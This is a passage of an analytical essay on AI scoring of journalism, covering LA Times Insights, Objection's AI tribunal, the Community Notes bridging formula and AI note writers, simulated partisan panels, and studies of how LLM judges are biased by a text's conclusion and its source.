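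The labels caused less controversy, but they depend on what "left" and "right" mean. Matt K. Lewis, a self-described Reagan Republican, wrote a column accusing the second Trump administration of callousness, and Insights labelled it "center-left". Associated Press' *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) reports that Lewis was amused and attributed the label to his criticism of Trump. The label makes sense if "right" means supporting the current Republican president, but much less if it means believing what Reagan Republicans believe. A rater has to adopt one of these meanings to label the column, and if nobody chooses, the meaning will in effect depend on the model's training. Lewis otherwise liked Insights and thought its counterpoints were very fair, though his own label suggested to him that such labels don't mean much.

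Other people wanted the tool removed altogether. Mariel Garza, who had resigned as editorials editor over the Harris decision, told the Associated Press that a bias meter was "kind of an insult to intelligence". Techdirt's *The LA Times’ Political Rating “AI” Is A Silly Joke* argued that the tool would inevitably reflect its owner's biases. The known mistakes are weak evidence for that, since nothing in Lewis's label or the Klan note suggests that Soon-Shiong's opinions shaped the output. His influence is much easier to see in the decision to attach opposing views at all.

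The paper kept Insights on opinion pieces and off news stories. It never launched a separate bias meter, to Becerra's relief. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Insights*, the feature's own page, was still online in July 2026. It carried a notice that the editorial staff do not create the analysis and that the analysis "makes no judgment on the quality" of any journalism. The notice disclaims the newsroom's responsibility for the labels, but it does not explain who decided what "center-left" means.

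### Objection's paid verdicts

Objection, a company launched on April 15, 2026, offered to rule on whether journalism was true. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, is a lawyer who led the campaign behind the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy lawsuit, which bankrupted the news site Gawker in 2016. The investor Peter Thiel secretly paid for that lawsuit and also backed Objection. In its launch announcement, the company promised to subject the media's claims to "systematic investigation and judgment by artificial intelligence".

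According to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*, anyone who paid at least $2,000 could challenge any public statement. The company notified the author, who could reply with a correction or evidence. Investigators, some formerly of the CIA or FBI, gathered more evidence with the help of AI, and an "AI tribunal" gave a verdict. The verdict was binding if everyone had agreed to arbitration. If the author refused to take part, the company published a non-binding verdict anyway.

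The tribunal's jury consisted of models from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, according to Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI*. Some models built the case for each side, others looked for flaws, and a third group checked the result against explicit standards. The company claimed that "model diversity cancels blind spots", but that would be true only if the models had different blind spots.

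Objection's help page, *How AI-Powered Judgments Work*, explains that the jury considered only the evidence before it and decided which side was more convincing. The jury's decisions therefore depended heavily on how the company ranked the evidence. The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* reports that Objection ranked evidence by "proximity to the underlying event". Primary sources such as court filings, emails and transaction records ranked highest, and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" ranked lowest.

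The effect is easiest to see in a case that D'Souza called a good fit. In April 2026, FBI director Kash Patel sued The Atlantic over a report that accused him of excessive drinking and unexplained absences. The magazine cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, and Patel strongly denied the claims. Under Objection's ranking, such a story starts at a serious disadvantage, however many sources it cites. An editor who knows who the sources are and has compared their accounts might reasonably trust them over an on-the-record denial.

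An account of a conversation depends on memory in a way that a bank record doesn't, and readers can't question a source they can't identify. But people who could lose their jobs often won't give their names, and the organisation they are accusing often holds the documents. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* points out that reporting on Watergate and on torture at Abu Ghraib relied on anonymous sources. The ranking favours people who control records over people who inform on them. That is an editorial judgement, but it isn't obviously left-wing or right-wing, because it would protect officials of whichever party was in power.

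D'Souza did offer a way around the problem. Journalists could identify a source to Objection's AI, and the company would certify that it had verified the source. A whistleblower would then have to trust a company whose backer had financed the destruction of a news site.

The company also planned to give each journalist a credibility score, the "Honor Index". City AM's *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel* reports that the index would penalise anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised language, and Objection's *How It Works* adds that the tribunal's judgments would affect the score. People will disagree about which language is politicised. Some would mark down a reporter for writing "undocumented immigrant" and others for writing "illegal immigrant". A sample scorecard that Popular Information saw also penalised reporters who didn't take part in the company's investigations.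 That penalty is a mistake whatever one's politics, because a reporter's willingness to cooperate with Objection has little to do with the accuracy of the reporting.

D'Souza's main defence was that AI is more consistent than people. He told SAN that human judges are overworked and underpaid, and that his AI, unlike them, isn't swayed by hunger, tiredness or a litigant's looks. He also cited a paper by two University of Chicago legal scholars. The Intercept reports that in one of the paper's tests, an AI cited precedent in 99% of its decisions and human judges in 61%. But the scholars reject the conclusion that the AI is the better judge. They say it decided "like law students", whereas human judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. D'Souza replied that judges with that freedom may go easier on an attractive defendant.

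He has a point about consistency, but applying a ranking of evidence consistently does not show that the ranking is right. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told SAN that any such system is biased because people decide what it should prioritise. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called Objection a recipe for chilling press freedom and sending mobs after journalists. She said she would worry more about AI giving the verdicts "an air of objectivity" if she thought anyone would take them seriously. The company's supporters included Viet Dinh, former chief legal officer of Fox Corp., who said it supplied "the facts to belie the myths".

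Objection never had much of a record to judge it by. About two weeks after the launch, Popular Information counted three rulings, all in cases started by Objection employees. The rulings were that Brigitte Macron is not a man (one model's confidence score was 89%), that sexual abuse took place at a Christian summer camp in Missouri, and that the podcaster Joe Rogan did not recommend a livestock dewormer for Covid-19.

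Objection fell short of its own standards in one unfinished case. It challenged a reporter at The Mirror, a British newspaper, over a claim that Amazon workers had to keep working around a dead colleague. The Mirror had taken the claim, with credit, from another outlet, The Western Edge. The Intercept found that Objection's evidence included other outlets' versions of the story but not the original, even though its system ranked evidence by closeness to the event. The investigator was also anonymous. D'Souza said the company would withhold the name until the case ended because somebody rich and powerful might try to bribe a named investigator, which is much the same reason journalists protect their sources.

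Here & Now's *Objection* (2026) reported that Gary Baum, a journalist at The Hollywood Reporter, was baffled by an email saying that someone had filed an objection to something he wrote.

The company took its site down in late May 2026, shortly after The Intercept interviewed D'Souza, and posted a notice there that it was "rebuilding for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that the team was reworking the site because customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. The site does not seem to have relaunched.

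### Applying a value-laden rubric alike to all sides

Defenders of AI scoring can accept almost all of this and still reasonably argue that a rubric containing somebody's values can treat left and right the same.

If a left-wing outlet and a right-wing outlet both score 0.9 on corrections and 0.5 on separating news from opinion, both get 0.78 with weights of 70/30 and 0.62 with weights of 30/70. The weights change the score, but the two outlets stay equal. If the right-wing outlet got 0.68 while the left-wing one got 0.78, no weights applied to both could explain the gap, and the rater would be treating them differently. The argument from values therefore rules out neutral criteria but not impartial application. Fisher and colleagues leave room for this reply, since their uniform neutrality is close to impartial application and they accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for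 people who share the underlying values, such as tolerance. Experiments are needed to test whether language models apply criteria in the same way across viewpoints.

However, applying a rubric impartially isn't enough to make its scores fair. A rubric that took off a point whenever an outlet wrote "climate emergency" would apply to every outlet but mostly lower one side's scores. Somebody would still have to defend that criterion on its merits.

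Vague criteria leave the value judgement to whoever applies them. Two raters could sincerely penalise different words as "politicised language". A criterion such as "Did the outlet publish a correction within a week of learning of the error?" leaves much less to the rater, though somebody still had to choose the one-week limit.

An operator can also publish the judgement rather than hide it in a total. The statement "A ranks above B if corrections carry more than half the weight" is true whatever weight a reader prefers. Readers who see both sub-scores can work out which outlet they would rank first. This works well for a reference page, but less well for a news feed, which has to put either A or B first.

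## The case for scores built on agreement across viewpoints

Proponents of scoring content by agreement across viewpoints ask how groups that usually disagree judge the same content, rather than looking for the right weights. Some favour bridging, which rewards content that both sides approve of. Others would publish each group's score separately so readers can compare them.

Suppose Republicans rate the minimum-wage article 4 out of 5 for fairness and Democrats rate it 2, while both parties rate a second article 3. With equal numbers from each party, both articles average 3. A bridging system would rank the second article higher. A system that reports each party's ratings separately would show 4 and 2 for the minimum-wage article, and 3 and 3 for the second. The main attraction of both systems is that they don't need a definition of fairness that both parties share.

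### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest bridging system is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the designers, Keith Coleman recalls wanting notes that "people who normally disagree" would find helpful, even on polarising topics such as Covid. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. X releases its code and ratings so that anyone can audit them.

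The software turns the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one from four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous this rater is compared with the rest. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on a single line of disagreement. The software infers them from the ratings alone, giving similar factors to people who rate the same notes alike. If a rater and a note fall on the same side of zero, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model has allowed for generosity and viewpoint, and it mainly determines whether X shows the note.

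For a simple example, set the overall mean and the rater intercepts to zero, and put one camp of raters at +1 and the other at −1. Everyone in the +1 camp gives note P a 1 and everyone in the −1 camp gives it a 0, so

note intercept + note factor = 1
note intercept − note factor = 0

and both the intercept and the factor are 0.5. Both camps give note Q an average of 0.8, so its intercept is 0.8 and its factor is 0. Now suppose that four fifths of the raters belong to the +1 camp.

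| Note | Rating from +1 camp | Rating from −1 camp | Plain average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

A plain average can't separate the two notes because the larger camp's enthusiasm for P offsets the smaller camp's rejection. The intercept separates them easily, and its value would be the same if the camps were equal in size.

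X's version also includes penalties that pull the intercepts and factors towards zero. As Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model credits approval to shared viewpoint where it can. To appear on X, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some further checks. (These cut-offs don't carry over to notes P and Q, because the real mean and rater intercepts are not zero.)

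The penalty makes the threshold partly a test of how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as about nine extra ratings of zero:

note intercept = average remainder × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the remainder is the part of a rating that the other terms don't explain. If the remainder averages 0.6, ten ratings produce an intercept of 0.32, and it takes 18 to reach 0.40. Oddly, another "helpful" rating can then disqualify the note. Suppose the nineteenth rater likes nearly everything, so their "helpful" leaves a remainder of only 0.1. The intercept drops to 0.39, and the note no longer qualifies.

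X runs several versions of this model, which apply the same formula to different sets of ratings, such as those from countries where the program is new or those on a single topic (Community Notes, 2025). Under another rule in the documentation, X marks a note that both sides dislike as "not helpful" if it has at least three raters on each side, an average rating of 0.4 or less from each side, and an average of 0.3 or less across the two. Notes that qualify as neither "helpful" nor "not helpful" stay at "needs more ratings".

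### AI writers and predicted approval

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. People still rate every note, and the same formula decides which ones appear. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program, report that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes X shows each day by 86%. Their own system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of the notes X displayed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

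It manages this by predicting what raters will approve:

1. A small neural network estimates whether a post is likely to end up with a published note. In the largest feed, it passes 17% of posts.
2. Two versions of xAI's Grok model research the post and draft notes.
3. Another Grok model, which the team trained on past ratings, predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful. Further models check its sources and compare it with recent failures.
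4. After submission, a statistical model receives counts of the ratings from raters on each side and in the middle. It deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

The models in the last two steps are AI raters that judge drafts by approval across camps. Volunteers have the final say over the notes they see, but these models decide which of the Community Writer's drafts reach them. If a model wrongly predicts that volunteers would reject a kind of note, those notes may never get the ratings that would have exposed the mistake. Other writers give some protection, since 30% of posts with a published note had no AI proposal.

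The choice of which posts get notes is also becoming concentrated. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and argued that the accounts' topics and languages reflect how their operators set them up. Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them. His reply addresses the notes' quality but not the choice of posts, since bridging doesn't control which posts, or which party's posts, attract notes. X has also begun to combine AI and human authors. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature from February 2026 in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers refine it through ratings and suggestions.

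R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think-tank study of 31,464 AI notes, found that 18.0% earned "helpful" status, more than double the rate for human notes. The gap may partly reflect which posts each group writes about, since AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system submitted 1,614 notes, using Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing. People wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later, though, and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes), which the formula penalises.

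Li and Bakker also looked at the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters both scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. For right-leaning raters, the difference was about 0.01. On these figures, it would be fairer to say that AI notes did better with the left and centre and no worse with the right than to say, as Li and Bakker do, that they did better across the political spectrum. One possible reason is that AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and CNN far more often than human notes did.

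When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 against 0.18). Raters who had reservations about a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if AI had written it (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had treated a joke as a serious claim and corrected it.

### Separate scores and simulated panels

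Reporting a separate score for each camp keeps information that bridging discards. A low bridging score could mean that both parties dislike an article or that one party loves it, and separate scores show which. Li and Bakker's results also show the benefit, since an overall average would have hidden how little right-leaning raters preferred the AI notes.

A feed still needs a single number to rank each article. A simple option is the lower of the two camp scores, which gives the minimum-wage article a 2 and the second article a 3. But members of either party who understand the rule can then bury an article by rating it 1. The operator also has to choose the camps, and using only Democrats and Republicans leaves out independents and hides disagreements within each party.

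Recruiting a panel for every article would be slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to simulate the panel with a model. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method, which starts with a dataset in which people from different groups have labelled the same kind of content. The operator decides who sits on the jury, for example six Democrats and six Republicans. The system draws labellers from the dataset to fill those seats, predicts how each would label the new item, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of those averages.

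Jury learning requires the operator to state whose judgement counts, a choice that an ordinary classifier leaves implicit in its training data. But its main output is still an average, which can hide disagreement, so assessing agreement also requires looking at the predictions for individual jurors.

Language models offer a cheaper substitute, because an operator can tell one to answer as a conservative Republican or a liberal Democrat. Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models play members of the parliament and predict their votes. The models scored 0.793 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, and their simulated members broke with their political groups about as often as the real ones did. The models predicted abstentions badly. Politicians also leave a long public record, whereas a model has much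 less information when it plays an ordinary voter.

Models tend to caricature ordinary voters. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, and compared the models' answers with the human ones. The models exaggerated the gap between the parties. Their simulated opinions were also too consistent, with answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in human samples. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three on every measure, though it answered all the questions in one go, which may have encouraged consistency.

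Adjusting the answers within each party removed the excess gap between the parties, but the correlations stayed wrong. This matters for bridging because agreement often depends on people who don't hold all of their party's opinions. A panel with too few of them will make content look more divisive than it is, and the operator may reject articles that real Democrats and Republicans would both accept.

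*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' endorsements of persuasive political messages are much more polarised when the models play partisans than when they play someone neutral. Real partisans are polarised too, so without a human comparison this doesn't show that the models exaggerate. A model's own opinions may also affect how it plays a partisan. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) studies simulated partisans reading Spanish party leaders' posts. It cites earlier research in which 14 models were neutral to positive about the Socialist Pedro Sánchez and markedly negative about Santiago Abascal of the far-right Vox, a bias that a simulation of a Vox voter has to overcome.

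For now, simulated partisans seem useful for finding articles that might divide people, but they are a poor basis for a published "Republicans' rating", at least until the operator has checked it against ratings from actual Republicans.

### Agreement and truth

Opponents of bridging point out that people can agree on something false and disagree about something true. In the simple example, a true note that gets a 1 from one camp and a 0 from the other has an intercept of 0.5. A false note that splits raters the same way has the same intercept, so the formula cannot distinguish the two.

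Supporters reply that the notes X publishes have mostly been accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. One reason may be that raters reward evidence. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites research in which a link to an outside source more than doubled the odds that a rater would find a note helpful.

This is good evidence that cross-camp approval and accuracy go together on one contentious subject. But that subject has plenty of authoritative sources, and the evidence can't show how many accurate notes fail to win approval. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, note that it is hard to label notes as true or false without drawing criticism from one or both camps, so they judge scoring methods by other properties, such as how quickly the scores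 settle and how well they resist manipulation.

A published note has passed a fairly demanding test. The status "needs more ratings" covers unpublished notes that are false, ones that are true but unwelcome to one side, and ones that too few people have rated.

### Notes that get no verdict

Most notes are not published. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post already have. Meta publishes about 6%.

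X publishes the smallest share of notes on the subjects where readers might most want a neutral judge. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, it published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 9.0% on Covid and vaccines, 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes alongside data on political ideology in 13 countries, and their title summarises their criticism: *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) argues that the features that make the system credible also limit what it can do about polarising content.

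One reply is that many of these notes lack ratings rather than agreement. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every main test except the intercept threshold. A third would have met the threshold if they had received more ratings like those they already had.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong as that behind five notes X has already published. The comparison covers eight measures, including support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. A note must also still qualify after one additional strongly negative rating. On 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 publications to X's 91,670. Laprevotte checked the quality of the added notes using ratings from people whom X had shown notes at random. Among ratings that were clearly for or against, 85.8% of those on the added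 notes were "helpful", compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's system published and 90.8% for all notes X published.

A shortage of ratings also explains most of the gap between languages. X publishes 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. Greek notes have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this difference, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%.

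More ratings won't help when the camps really disagree. Supporters can argue that showing nothing is then the honest result, and for a note under a post that is at least defensible. But a reader who sees no note can't tell whether raters are split or nobody has rated the post. An operator who has to label every article would do better to say "raters disagree" and show each camp's score.

### Organised raters

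People who know that a note needs support from both camps can try to block it by getting their own camp to vote against it. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, had posted a baseless claim that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A note correcting the claim reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this, but researchers found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and one other channel.

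*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests X's open-source algorithm, which filters out people whose ratings repeatedly conflict with the eventual result, on simulated ratings. The filter worked well when hostile raters were rare. But when about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, they changed the results enough to get past the filter, and no helpful notes were published.

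X has more than a million raters, so 12% would be well over 100,000 people, and a collapse on that scale seems unlikely. Attacks on single notes are much easier, because the median note has 37 ratings and a large channel needs only a few dozen followers registered as raters. Organised accounts can also feign agreement between camps to promote a note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) concentrates on the core formula but lists safeguards that X has added around it, including software that detects groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period to gather more ratings before a note appears.

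Goyal and colleagues suggest giving more influence to people whose ratings track the notes' estimated quality after adjusting for ideology. In tests on 45 million real ratings, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy on high-traffic notes, and simulated attacks moved the scores much less. However, estimated quality comes from the raters themselves, so someone who is right when most others are wrong will lose influence.

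Making notes harder to suppress can also make them easier to promote. Under Laprevotte's rule, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they promoted published, up from 4.0%.

### More than one kind of disagreement

X's formula places everyone on one line, which in practice mostly runs from left to right. Two conservatives who disagree about whether to trust public health agencies may sit at the same point on it. If both approve a note about vaccines, they have agreed despite a real division, but the formula treats them as people with the same viewpoint.

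Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by adding factors to the model and predicting ratings they had held back. In a test on 55.7 million ratings, a second factor cut the prediction error by 6.0%, and a third factor cut it by only 0.3%. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions, because notes on Covid and Ukraine sit at its far end. That label is uncertain, but a second kind of disagreement does seem to exist. The second factor still helped predict how people rated notes on Covid and Ukraine when their positions were estimated without those notes.

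Goyal and colleagues defend using a single dimension. In the US Congress, one dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in votes, and most people on X have rated fewer than 1% of notes, so extra factors could fit noise. X gives a similar reason for using one factor and expects to add more as its data grow. The concern about noise is reasonable, but the extra factors improved predictions of ratings held out of training, which fitting noise would not have done. Congress is also a doubtful guide to the public, since party discipline makes members vote along one dimension even when their opinions are more varied.

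The second division is closely linked to what X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly split left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding this factor to the formula would not get the most divisive notes published, because their intercepts stay low with or without it.

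X would have to change the rule. It could require agreement across both divisions, which would leave even more posts without a note, or accept agreement across either one, which would allow notes that people who distrust institutions overwhelmingly reject. The ratings can show that both divisions exist, but someone at X still has to decide which of them a note must bridge.

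## Whether a model can rate a text without rating its conclusion or its source

A model grading how well the minimum-wage article supports its claims might give it a low score because the model's training favours the opposite view of minimum wages, or a high score because the newspaper has a good reputation. Either mistake would undermine the main argument for AI scoring, which is that a model can treat both sides alike. Researchers test for these mistakes by changing only the conclusion, or only the source, and checking whether the score changes.

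### Scores that follow the conclusion

LLM judges are known for "fallacy oversight", which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as ignoring errors in the reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar fault in models that score arguments. They collected 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, with matched arguments for opposite positions, and had 15 models score arguments for persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

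The simplest arguments are single sentences with no support. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6, while human raters gave both a 1. Every model showed the same tendency. On harmful claims, such as stereotypes, the average gap between a claim and its negation ran from 0.78 points for Qwen3 4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. The largest gaps came from Tülu 3 8B on misinformation, at about 3.4 points, more than half of the six-point distance between the lowest and highest scores. Zahraei and colleagues also found that a bare assertion could outscore a well-crafted argument for the other side.

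The models may have taken "persuasive" to mean "likely to convince people", and true statements convince more people. To check, the researchers tried four prompt wordings, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. No wording removed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation, and telling the model to set agreement aside widened it in 35% to 43% of conditions.

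Zahraei and colleagues read the explanations that eight models generated for scoring a bare assertion 5 or higher. Of these explanations, 88% acknowledged that the assertion had no evidence, despite the high score. The other 12% credited the assertion with studies or expert support that it did not mention.

These results could mean that the models were simply scoring texts on whether they were true. The researchers ruled this out with an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect, and the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7.

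This is good evidence that what a model has learned about a subject can cause the bias, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect. The average shifts were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points, much less than in the published examples, and the training was extreme, with the model going through the praising documents 40 times and the critical ones 500 times. Its scores also seem to have been erratic to begin with. In the published examples, it initially gave "Soriel Anvik is smart" a 1 but "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7.

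### Essays, debates and fact-checks

Zahraei and colleagues then repeated the test on three other tasks, using 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the first, models graded well-written essays that had the same structure but opposite conclusions. In the second, they judged debates in which both speakers structured their speeches the same way. In the third, they checked a claim against an authoritative document that supported it, even though the claim conflicted with what the models had learned. Results on all three tasks have been published for four models.

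| Model | Essay points lost for a harmful conclusion | Debate points gained by the true side (harmful claims) | Rate at which prior belief overrode the document (misinformation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |

Models differ greatly, and the size of the difference depends on the task. Llama graded essays almost without regard to their conclusions, but it usually overrode the document when checking facts. An operator who tested Llama only on essays would badly misjudge how it checks facts.

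The fact-checking result is also less clearly a failure. A fact-checker should reject a document that says bleach cures Covid. But rejecting a document would do harm if it contained new wage statistics and the model relied instead on figures from its training.

Whether a rater should consider a text's conclusion depends on the rubric. A rater of factual accuracy has to judge whether the conclusion is true, while a rater of argument quality or even-handedness should mostly ignore that question. Problems arise when an operator publishes a quality score that partly measures the rater's agreement with the conclusion.

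### From false claims to political disputes

It isn't clear how much of this applies to an article about the minimum wage. AI companies train models much harder to reject medical falsehoods and racial stereotypes than to reject either side of a dispute about wages. The dataset contains 473 subjective claims, but the gaps quoted above all come from the harmful claims and misinformation.

There is some reason to expect smaller gaps on subjects that developers leave alone. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap at successive stages of Tülu 3's training. On misinformation, it was 2.44 points after the model had learned from example conversations, rose to 3.29 after it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and ended at 3.14. The later training, in which developers teach a model what to approve of, therefore widened the gap by 0.70 points.

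But this can happen without a false statement, as the invented doctor shows. The researchers also built 2,947 pairs of sentences that differ only in the name of a social group. GPT-4o mini declined to say whether atheists or Jews are more moral, but when rating bare assertions for persuasiveness, it gave "Atheists are moral" a 5 and "Jews are moral" a 2. Gemma 2 9B gave a 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property and a 1 to the same statement about white people. These are hand-picked examples, but they involve the kinds of groups that political arguments are often about.

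*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a contrary result. Models debated subjective questions, sometimes defending positions that went against their prior beliefs, and an LLM judge rated those arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments that matched the debaters' beliefs. A judge from another model family may have held different beliefs from the debaters, though. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that judges always favor familiar opinions, but it doesn't rule out that they favor their own.

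Size alone evidently doesn't fix the problem. DeepSeek V3.2, by far the largest of the open models, had a gap of 2.51 points on harmful claims, close to the worst, while the tiny Qwen3 4B had the smallest gap. Gemma 2's 9B and 27B versions had almost identical gaps (1.86 and 1.82). Most of the 15 models are small and none is a current frontier system, so whether newer training methods fix the problem is an open question. A fairly small test using mirrored pairs on ordinary political topics could answer it.

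### Truthfulness training and political lean

A model can pick up political preferences from training that has no political purpose. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score another model's answers during training. They first tested three existing reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

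Those models had learned from people's preferences, which might have been political, so Fulay and colleagues trained new ones only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and very obvious facts. They found little political content in any of them and removed it. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. Larger models usually leaned further left.

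The results by topic don't fit very well with the idea that the truth leans left. The models' leftward lean was strong on climate change, where facts are at stake, but also on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. The researchers also checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely share a style of writing. A shared style explained the pattern for the dataset of obvious facts but not for the other datasets, and the cause remained unknown.

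The experiment is limited because all 12 combinations used models from one family, Pythia, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. If Pythia's original training text linked true-sounding statements with left-wing ones, every version would inherit the link, and the 11 results out of 12 would be closer to one independent result than to 11. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a later paper, makes this more plausible by tracing value biases in reward models to pretraining, the stage before developers align a model. The political statements also came from GPT-3.5, so they may reflect how that model represents each side's views.

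Hagendorff's argument that an honest model must lean left relies partly on findings of this kind. These findings would support the argument much better if reward models from several unrelated families gave the same result on political statements written by actual partisans.

### Scores that follow the source

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, changed the stated author of a text without changing the text itself. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements per topic on 24 contentious topics, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 assessments. In one condition the prompt gave no source, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or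 the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for almost every topic and pairing of models. This figure measures how far the models agreed with the statements, not how often their verdicts matched. The models had written the statements themselves, and most were moderate. On the more contentious topic of Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement with Grok's statements averaged only 56%.

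Adding "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek, the Chinese one, changed most, with a drop of 6.2 points across the whole dataset compared with no source. On politics and international relations the drops were bigger:

- DeepSeek Reasoner: 24.4 points
- Grok 2: 14.2 points
- Mistral: 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant
- o3-mini: 2.6 points

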